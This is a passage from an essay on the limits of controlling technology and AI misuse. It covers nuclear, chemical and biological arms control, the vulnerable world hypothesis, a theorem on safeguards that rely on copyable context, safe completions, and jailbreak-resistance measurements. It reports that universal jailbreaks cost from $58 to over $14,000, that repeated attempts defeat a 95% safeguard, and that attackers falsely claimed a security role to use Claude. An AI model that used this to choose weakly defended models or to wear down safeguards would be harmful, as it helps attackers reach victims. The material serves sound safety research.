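Another approach is to ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking roughly 20 tweets for each participant by whether the person wanted more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. People may sincerely prefer an echo chamber. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally valued tweets by favoring the less hostile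 ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

One feed in the Bluesky experiment demoted constant posters and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted constructive posts. Users saw less toxic and outraged content than with the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Because this feed does not depend on each user's stated wishes, it avoids the echo chamber that Milli and colleagues found. But it gives the designers more say over what counts as constructive.

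Another method rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes uses it to choose which user-written corrections appear under a post. In simplified form, the software models a person's rating of a note as *q* + *v* × *u*, where *u* is the rater's position on a scale that often resembles the political left and right, *v* is the note's slant towards one end, and *q* is the note's helpfulness after accounting for slant. The software estimates all three from past ratings and selects notes with a high *q*.

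Suppose 80% of raters are at +1 on this scale and 20% are at −1. The majority gives note A a perfect 1 and the minority gives it 0, while both groups give note B 0.7. Note A has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.7. But A's ratings fit *q* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.5, while B's fit *q* = 0.7 and *v* = 0, so the method chooses B. A large group therefore can't get a note chosen just by voting together, as it could if the method only counted likes.

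Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that people who saw notes chosen this way were less likely to share the posts they were attached to. But most proposed notes never get enough agreement to appear, and a false claim may spread widely before one does. The notes also don't determine the order of posts, so they are only indirect evidence for ranking a whole feed this way.

Whether companies will adopt such repairs depends partly on how much engagement they would lose. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement when they hid polarising posts, though a larger study might have confirmed a small one, and people reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group. The browser-extension study that ProMarket describes hid a broader range of toxic posts on several platforms, and people spent less time there as a result. The loss probably depends on which posts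 a platform demotes and how many.

The record of social media therefore provides good evidence about incentives, but much weaker evidence that alignment is technically infeasible. Several fixes worked at least moderately well. For example, Facebook's emergency changes probably reduced the reach of untrustworthy news in 2020, and some employees say the company later withdrew them because it wanted to grow.

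## Dangerous technologies whose misuse was limited

Facebook's managers could largely decide when to make the feed safer and when to stop. Governments much more tightly controlled some more dangerous technologies that the usual list of failures leaves out. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hijacked aircraft and ozone-destroying chemicals could all have done far more harm than they have so far.

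Governments controlled who could get these technologies and how people used them, but nobody gave the technologies themselves good values. These cases are therefore evidence about whether people can limit misuse, and only weak evidence about whether a machine can have values of its own.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In early 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought there might be as many as 25 in the 1970s. Today there are nine, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

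Kennedy's warning was conditional: he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and said "unless we are successful". A partial ban followed that year, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. But an earlier forecast of his had also been too high. In a 1960 debate, he said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). Only five had tested a bomb by then, even though the NPT did not exist yet. The forecasts were probably too high partly because few countries wanted a bomb or could afford one.

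Controls still made a difference, largely because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.71% uranium-235, while weapons typically use uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. The amount of uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant must equal the amount leaving it, so if the waste is 0.3% uranium-235, each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium requires (0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.0071 − 0.003), or about 220 kilograms, of natural uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, and producing that much requires about six tonnes of natural uranium.

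Six tonnes of uranium is not especially hard to find. Enriching it takes thousands of centrifuges, and governments can monitor trade in their specialised parts. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons must also let IAEA inspectors check their records against the material they hold. Between visits, the inspectors use seals and cameras to help them notice missing material before anyone turns it into a weapon.

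Iraq had a large secret nuclear programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up stronger rules that let it take samples at places a government had not declared, and many countries accepted them. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

The need for fissile material is also a weaker barrier to building bombs than it sounds. SIPRI notes that any country with a civilian nuclear industry can produce this material. It also counts 265 tonnes of separated plutonium that is not directly available for weapons but is not under international safeguards either. That would be enough for about 33,000 bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb.

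### Near misses and expired treaties

Limiting the number of nuclear states did not make the existing weapons safe. SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The total is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the stockpiles available for use grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year.

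Several false alarms could have started a war. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to register five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

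During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Export controls and inspections could not have helped in any of these cases.

The treaties are now weaker than they have been for decades. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, ending more than half a century of mutual limits and monitoring, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ (*Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*). Hilotin (2026) adds in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that no successor involving China has been agreed.

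In May 2026, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to reach agreement for the third time in a row, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports. The conference's president called this "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty still binds its 191 members, however.

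Nuclear inspection has also weakened. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 with the stated aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. SIPRI judges that the attacks undermined this aim because they led to the end of the IAEA's continuous monitoring there.

In November 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Kennedy's forecast was wrong for the 1970s, but the number of nuclear states may not stay at nine.

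### Chemical weapons and the problem of chlorine

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 members and bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. By 2023, members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had verified the destruction.

Syria shows that eliminating a country's declared chemical weapons may not eliminate all of them. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the OPCW thought it had eliminated Syria's declared programme by 2016. SIPRI reports that later OPCW investigations proved Syria had broken the convention and used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In 2025, a new Syrian government promised to help dismantle what was left.

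The chemicals Syrian forces used included chlorine, which water companies need for disinfection. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers such chemicals by banning any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. Defining weapons by intent avoids the trouble governments had when they defined intrusion software by what the code does. However, inspectors can count shells filled with nerve agent much more easily than they can establish what someone plans to do with a tank of chlorine.

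Countries may also have given up chemical weapons partly because the weapons weren't very useful. Soldiers can wear masks, the wind can blow gas back at the attacker, and ordinary explosives usually work better. Giving them up is therefore weaker evidence that countries would give up a technology they badly want, as many want AI.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 190 members but no system for verifying that they comply. Checking would be hard because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. A few cells can multiply into a large supply, so inspectors can't account for bacteria by weight as they do for plutonium.

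The Soviet Union was one of the three governments chosen to hold the treaty's official copies, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the programme's real size only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible for the leak.

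The largest known violation lasted most of two decades. Members are still trying to strengthen the treaty, but SIPRI reports that procedural deadlock prevented them from adopting a final report in 2025.

Even so, biological attacks have been rare, apparently in part because they are difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have hurt anyone. It then turned to sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial.

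Similarly, when Hong and colleagues gave novices AI models and a laboratory, a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle. But this protection lasts only while the work stays hard, and SIPRI warns that AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are making the life sciences more accessible.

### Screening airline passengers

Hijackers seized, or tried to seize, well over a hundred American aircraft between 1968 and 1972. Many wanted to go to Cuba, and others demanded ransoms. Airlines resisted searching everybody because they thought customers would hate it. In November 1972, three hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into a nuclear research reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. From January 1973, the American government required airlines to screen every passenger and cabin bag.

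Hijacking attempts fell from roughly 30 in 1972 to one or two in 1973. Screening probably explains much of the drop, but in February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which made Cuba a much less attractive destination. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but other kinds of hostage-taking increased, so some of the harm probably moved elsewhere, as with car immobilisers.

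Screening also had a gap that took decades to become obvious. On 11 September 2001, hijackers boarded four aircraft with small blades, and their attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed hijackers wanted to survive. After the attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door, which worked as designed, to lock out his captain. He then crashed the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

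### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with structural harm, since nobody who bought a refrigerator meant to damage the atmosphere. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they were cheap, stable and safe to handle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

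A company that stopped selling CFCs on its own would have lost customers to its rivals, the same problem social media companies face. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by requiring countries to phase out CFCs together. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it gave poorer countries funding and more time to comply. A few large companies made most CFCs, and some expected to profit from the replacements.

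Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, though not over Antarctica until the 2060s. They can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they noticed that the amount of one banned CFC in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than expected, and traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The first widely used substitutes with no effect on ozone turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the members agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

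### How AI compares

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each condition made control easier. "Substitutes" means that people could give up the dangerous technology without losing much.

| | Physical bottleneck | Verifiable | Few actors | Visible harm | Cheap substitutes | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, fissile material | Mostly | Yes, states | Yes | Partly, an ally's protection | Very little in a war |
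| Chemical weapons | Partly, some ingredients | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, other weapons | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Weak | No | Partly | Partly, can look natural | Yes, other weapons | Little if contagious |
| Hijacking | Yes, the airport gate | Yes | No, any passenger | Yes | Yes, flying unarmed | Yes |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Yes, factories | Yes, air samples | Yes, few producers | Yes, from 1985 | Yes | Some, harm was slow |
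| AI | Partly | Weak | Partly | Partly | Mostly no | Disputed |

AI has a partial physical bottleneck because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) listed monitoring such resources as an idea worth exploring. But someone who downloads or steals a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it, and copying a model doesn't use it up. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is right about models that are already public, but less clearly right about who can build the next highly capable model.

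Verification is weak for a similar reason. A large data centre is hard to hide because it can use as much electricity as a city, but an outside observer can't tell whether its chips are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Even an inspector with full access to a model would face Arvan's objection that tests cover only a tiny part of what the model might do.

AI has few frontier developers but hundreds of millions of users, so its development is easier to control than its use. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to reduce the resources needed for attacks, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets.

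Some of the harm from AI is easy to see once somebody looks, as with the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. But companies took a long time to disclose such incidents, so even this kind of harm isn't always visible in time. A chatbot's slow influence on its users' opinions might never become visible.

AI compares worst with these technologies on the availability of safer substitutes. A refrigerator works just as well without CFCs, but a model that is good at finding software flaws for a bank will also be good at finding them for a thief. Limits on narrower uses are more promising. For example, hardly any customers need help with nerve agents, so refusing it would affect few of them. The room for error depends on the harm, since people can recover from fraud and most hacking but not from the failure MIRI describes.

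AI looks most like biology on these conditions, which is not very reassuring. The biological treaty failed to stop the worst violator, and much of the protection seems to have come from the difficulty of the work. Training frontier models looks more like the nuclear case, so controls on chips and large data centres have a better precedent than controls on models that anyone can download.

These comparisons are limited evidence. Five cases are too few to show which conditions mattered most, and all five are on the list because they turned out fairly well. An optimist who cites only these cases is being as selective as a pessimist who cites only the internet, social media and malware.

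### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nuclear weapons might have turned out much worse if physics had been slightly different. In the Aeon essay *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe imagine a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current. Nobody could have controlled such bombs by guarding uranium. Before physicists worked out the details, they could not have known that a bomb would need materials so hard to produce.

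In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones, such as nuclear weapons, are mixed, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with limited power to prevent crimes or make countries cooperate, and people with many different motives, including a few who would welcome mass destruction. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

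An easy bomb is only one kind of black ball. Another would give powerful states an incentive to strike first because they could win, and a third would give millions of people an incentive to each do a little damage, as a more severe form of global warming might. A technology could also have a danger that nobody notices beforehand. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

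Bostrom and van der Merwe treat the hypothesis as an open question, but think it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Eighty years without nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be about 92%, only about twice as high. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the lower one at about two in three.

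The near misses make the higher figure more plausible, although they could also mean that there were usually enough checks for someone to catch the mistake. The record is consistent with both good controls and a fair amount of luck, and we can't tell from it how much of each there was.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the broader worry. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or other means, and he worries that extreme cases lead to bad laws. The lack of such data is a good reason to doubt that the world is steadily becoming more fragile. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom's main point, because a black ball could be a single discovery that no trend in past damage would predict. But if no past data could count against a danger, that is also a reason to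 be careful about drastic action to prevent it.

Bostrom argues that stabilising a vulnerable world in general would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and that the case for these measures is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. According to a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls mass surveillance necessary only in the narrow case where a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions.

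The controls that worked in the past were much narrower than constant surveillance of everyone. Inspectors counted plutonium, and airport staff searched bags. Similar controls on AI would need something equally specific to monitor. Mass surveillance would itself be a dual-use technology, and the Chinese regulator's lists of political questions suggest that a government might use it for political control.

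## Whether an AI model can be built to refuse misuse

Even an AI model with excellent values can refuse a fraudster only if it can recognise one. This is difficult because an honest user and a criminal may send exactly the same words. Airport screening is easier, partly because a gun looks much the same whoever is carrying it.

### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that models usually can't be built to refuse misuse, because the harm depends on what happens after they answer. For example, the malicious part of a phishing email is normally the attachment or the linked web page, which a model drafting the email never sees.

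They make the same point about biology. Someone trying to produce a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about laboratory work, so a model could be sure of not helping only by refusing to discuss bioengineering at all. Propaganda is even harder to prevent, because a propagandist could ask a scrupulously honest model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

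Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They think models should refuse to make content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. Many developers solve this by having their models refuse to generate any nudity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile tradeoff, but think it would be absurd for a model to refuse to write any emails.

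Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thinks deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The example of nudity supports O'Keefe rather well. The model lacks the context, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but refusing still works tolerably because honest users lose little by it. So whether a model should refuse depends on how much honest users would lose, as well as on whether the model has the context. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they never claimed that training models to refuse is useless.

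Their argument is also somewhat weaker for AI agents than it was for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that carries out a whole attack has much more information than a chatbot that drafts one email, including whose computers it is entering. That information was enough for one of Anthropic's models to detect that its target was real and stop. But a user can still lie to an agent about having the owner's permission.

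### The least help an attacker can get

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, traced the difficulty to the model's inferring context from the request, since the person who wrote it may be lying. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) formalizes this observation as a theorem.

Suppose a security consultant asks a model to analyse a flaw in a client's software. An intruder could send the same request, claim the same job and give the same answers to any follow-up questions. In the theorem, such evidence is called copyable. The theorem concerns tasks where every useful answer has some malicious use, though the answer may be worth much more to one person than to the other.

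The model can choose between four answers. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Value for honest use | Value for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on reducing the risk | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Analysis of the flaw's root cause | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A complete working exploit | 1 | 0.95 |

Let *q* be the average value that the developer wants honest users to receive, and let Γ(*q*) be the least average help that attackers can get while honest users receive at least *q*. The model may vary its answers at random, giving answer *a* with probability *p*ₐ. If that answer is worth *h*ₐ to honest users and *m*ₐ to attackers, then Γ(*q*) is the smallest total of *p*ₐ*m*ₐ that any choice of probabilities can give while keeping the total of *p*ₐ*h*ₐ at least *q*.

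For *q* = 0.7, the best policy is to give the root-cause analysis every time, so Γ(0.7) = 0.3. Other policies also give honest users 0.7 but help attackers more. For example, a model that wrote the full exploit 70% of the time and otherwise refused would give attackers 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.

No single answer is worth 0.85 to honest users. The mix that reaches that average while helping attackers least is to give the root-cause analysis half the time and the exploit the other half, which is worth (0.7 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.85 to honest users and (0.3 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.625 to attackers. So Γ(0.85) = 0.625. Making the model moderately more useful to honest users has more than doubled its value to attackers, because the added usefulness comes from the most dangerous answer.

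An attacker who behaves like an honest user must receive the same mixture of answers. That mixture is worth at least *q* to honest users, so by the definition of Γ it is worth at least Γ(*q*) to the attacker. Having the model ask more questions doesn't help, because the attacker can copy honest users' replies to those as well. The developer can't reduce the value to the attacker below Γ(*q*), but can achieve Γ(*q*) by ignoring the conversation and drawing answers from the best mixture.

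For this kind of task, a model that is open to everyone and useful to honest people will therefore give some help to anyone who can imitate them well. The proof doesn't depend on the model's values or intelligence, so a wiser and kinder model would face the same limit, as would a human locksmith giving advice over the telephone. This is good support for the claim that alignment would not be enough to prevent misuse, but it doesn't support the claim that alignment is impossible.

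It also leaves open how large the problem is. In the example, a model that gave only advice on reducing the risk would help attackers by 0.05, which many people would accept. Γ counts everything in the answer that an attacker could use, even if a search engine would have supplied it. The result weakens if attackers imitate honest behaviour imperfectly. If their behaviour always differs from honest behaviour by at least 0.1 (where 0 means indistinguishable and 1 means completely different), the minimum at *q* = 0.7 could fall from 0.3 to as little as 0.2. A filter that catches only careless criminals still prevents some crime, because many criminals are careless.

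Some attackers are careful. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers had falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* treats this claim as a clear example of copyable evidence.

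Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was going on, banned the accounts and warned the victims, but the attackers had already broken into some organisations. This fits another argument Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2024, that detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than preventing it one request at a time. An investigator can read hundreds of requests from one account together and compare them with an attack that has happened.

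### Credentials and the limits on cyber models

The theorem's minimum depends on attackers being able to copy everything the model sees. A credential they can't copy, such as a verified role at a security company, changes the result.

Suppose 80% of honest users have such a credential and no attackers do. The developer can give the full exploit to everyone with a credential and refuse everyone else. Honest users then get 0.8 on average, and attackers get nothing. If the credential didn't exist, giving honest users the same average would have given attackers more than half of the exploit's value to them.

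To reach 0.85, the developer also has to give the remaining 20% of honest users an average of 0.25, since (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.85. The safest way is to offer them advice on reducing the risk five times out of six and refuse on the sixth. Attackers get the same treatment, which is worth about 0.042 to them, down from 0.625.

Now suppose that 10% of attackers steal or buy a credential. They get the full exploit, so the average for all attackers rises to (0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 0.042), or about 0.13, which is still much lower than 0.625. But a policy that helps honest users can no longer keep attackers at zero, because every group of users now includes some attackers.

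The theorem also sets a minimum accuracy for the credential. If honest and malicious uses were equally common, a developer aiming for *q* = 0.85 who wanted to keep attackers to 0.1 would need a credential that classified at least (1 + 0.625 − 0.1) ÷ 2, or about 76%, of uses correctly. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee that attackers will be kept to 0.1. The credential with the 10% leak is 85% accurate, counting both groups equally, but attackers still get 0.13.

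A credential needs to predict what people will do with the answer, which takes more than confirming who they are. If the FBI was right, the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a government biodefence scientist who would have passed almost any check. Credentials also leave some honest people worse off. In the example, honest people without a credential get a quarter of the value that everyone else gets. In practice, they might include the unpaid volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

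AI companies began to restrict access in this way in 2026, mostly because of hacking. OpenAI's programme for security work checks users' identities, roles and account security, and keeps its other safeguards in place. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of organisations access to its strongest hacking models for defensive work. Grith's *Mythos Proves AI Safety Can No Longer Live Inside the Model* puts the number at roughly 50 in April and 150 by June. Grith is a vendor with an interest in arguing that safety now requires controls outside the model, but a list of approved users is such a control.

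The United States government also intervened, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. It had Anthropic restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over national security concerns about their hacking ability, and Anthropic later re-released them. OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request while officials assessed the model, and launched it publicly on 9 July. These restrictions delayed wider access but did not permanently settle who should have it.

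### Safer answers to ambiguous requests

A developer can also lower Γ by finding better answers. Suppose the model learned to explain the flaw by showing how to repair it, and this was worth 0.7 to honest users but only 0.15 to attackers. Γ(0.7) would then fall from 0.3 to 0.15 without users having to prove who they are.

OpenAI tried something like this with GPT-5. It had trained its earlier models to judge whether a user meant harm and then either answer or refuse, which made their behaviour depend heavily on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

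The new method, "safe completion", is based on the content of the answer instead of a guess about the user's motive. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. For example, a complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a borderline answer 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, the highest reward of the four, so training would favour it.

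A model can also help by suggesting a better alternative. When asked about the fireworks, GPT-5 withheld the figures but offered to draw up a checklist of questions for the supplier. Under the same policy, a model may describe in broad terms how thieves commonly steal cars, but may not coach someone through stealing one. If users say outright that they intend harm, the model should refuse to give even the general information.

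Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and they also compared o3 with GPT-5. Safe completion made the models safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. The remaining mistakes were less serious, and the models became more helpful. The comparison between the experimental models is more convincing because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, but OpenAI carried out both comparisons.

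An outside test, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), found much more room for improvement. It used 115 sets of prompts, each with an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Unsafe answers scored zero, and safe ones scored from 0 to 1 based on how helpful they were. The 20 models tested averaged 0.42, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 0.56.

A perfect score isn't realistic, because a model can often do little safely with a malicious request. But even on the ambiguous requests alone, the average was only 0.48. The ranking may be biased, because GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and both were among the models tested.

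The most useful finding was that general answers about the risky topic were often unsafe, because they could still reveal a weak point. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. For instance, if someone asks how people get into office buildings unnoticed, a list of common weaknesses might help a burglar even without instructions. A checklist for securing one's own office would serve most honest askers better, though a burglar could also use it.

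### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

These methods matter only if users can't easily get around them. Researchers measure a model's safeguards by how much time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats them across many kinds of harmful request.

Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's replies. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to bypass it, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and held up about as well in automated tests.

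*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system that also uses signals from inside the model. It needed a fortieth of the computing of Anthropic's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got all eight of the test's forbidden questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is an impressive result, but an attacker who needed only one answer would not have to meet that standard.

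Developers' own tests can make their defences look stronger than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that a company has little reason to build the most powerful attack it can, because it might then have to admit that it was releasing a model people could use for hacking. They recommended that outsiders run such tests instead. The results of one outside test, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), support this recommendation. When the testers designed their attacks after seeing how each defence worked, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defences.

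The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but finding them has become much harder in some cases. For biological misuse, AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long with one leading model as with another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), who leads the AISI team that carries out these attacks, gives the times in *State of Jailbreaks* as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

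Protection is very uneven. In one comparison, Davies found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, presumably because developers had worked hardest on biology. More capable models were not much better protected, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements to engineering effort. This is encouraging about what is technically possible, but it also means that a company can sell a very capable model without doing that engineering.

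*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four leading models from different companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on each model and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field tested and $24 for one that worked for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, so FAR.AI estimated that a jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000.

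These figures are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools without much skill, so an expert might pay less. FAR.AI also tried only some of the known techniques, so the two strongest models may not be secure. But the difference between $58 and $14,000 is too large to dismiss, and FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a defence that some competitor already uses.

In Morrow's terms, such a defence raises the cost of a wrongful act. A cost of $14,000 would stop a bored teenager and probably most small-time criminals, but not an intelligence agency. The defence also does little good while a criminal can get similar help from a different model for $58. No rule required these four companies to match the best safeguards among them, as the law required an immobiliser in every new car.

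People can also get past a safeguard by trying repeatedly. If each new attempt has a probability *r* of success given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. At that rate, a safeguard that stops 95% of attempts would fail at least once in 50 attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Companies therefore need to notice repeated attempts and close the account, as well as block individual requests.

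Stricter blocking also harms legitimate users. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* cites a 2026 study in which models were unusually likely to refuse security staff doing authorised defensive work. The staff's questions sound like an attacker's because they concern the same flaws.

### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers, account bans and credentials depend on the developer running the model, so they give no protection once someone downloads an open-weight model. The theorem about copyable evidence doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the developer still controls what the model releases. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

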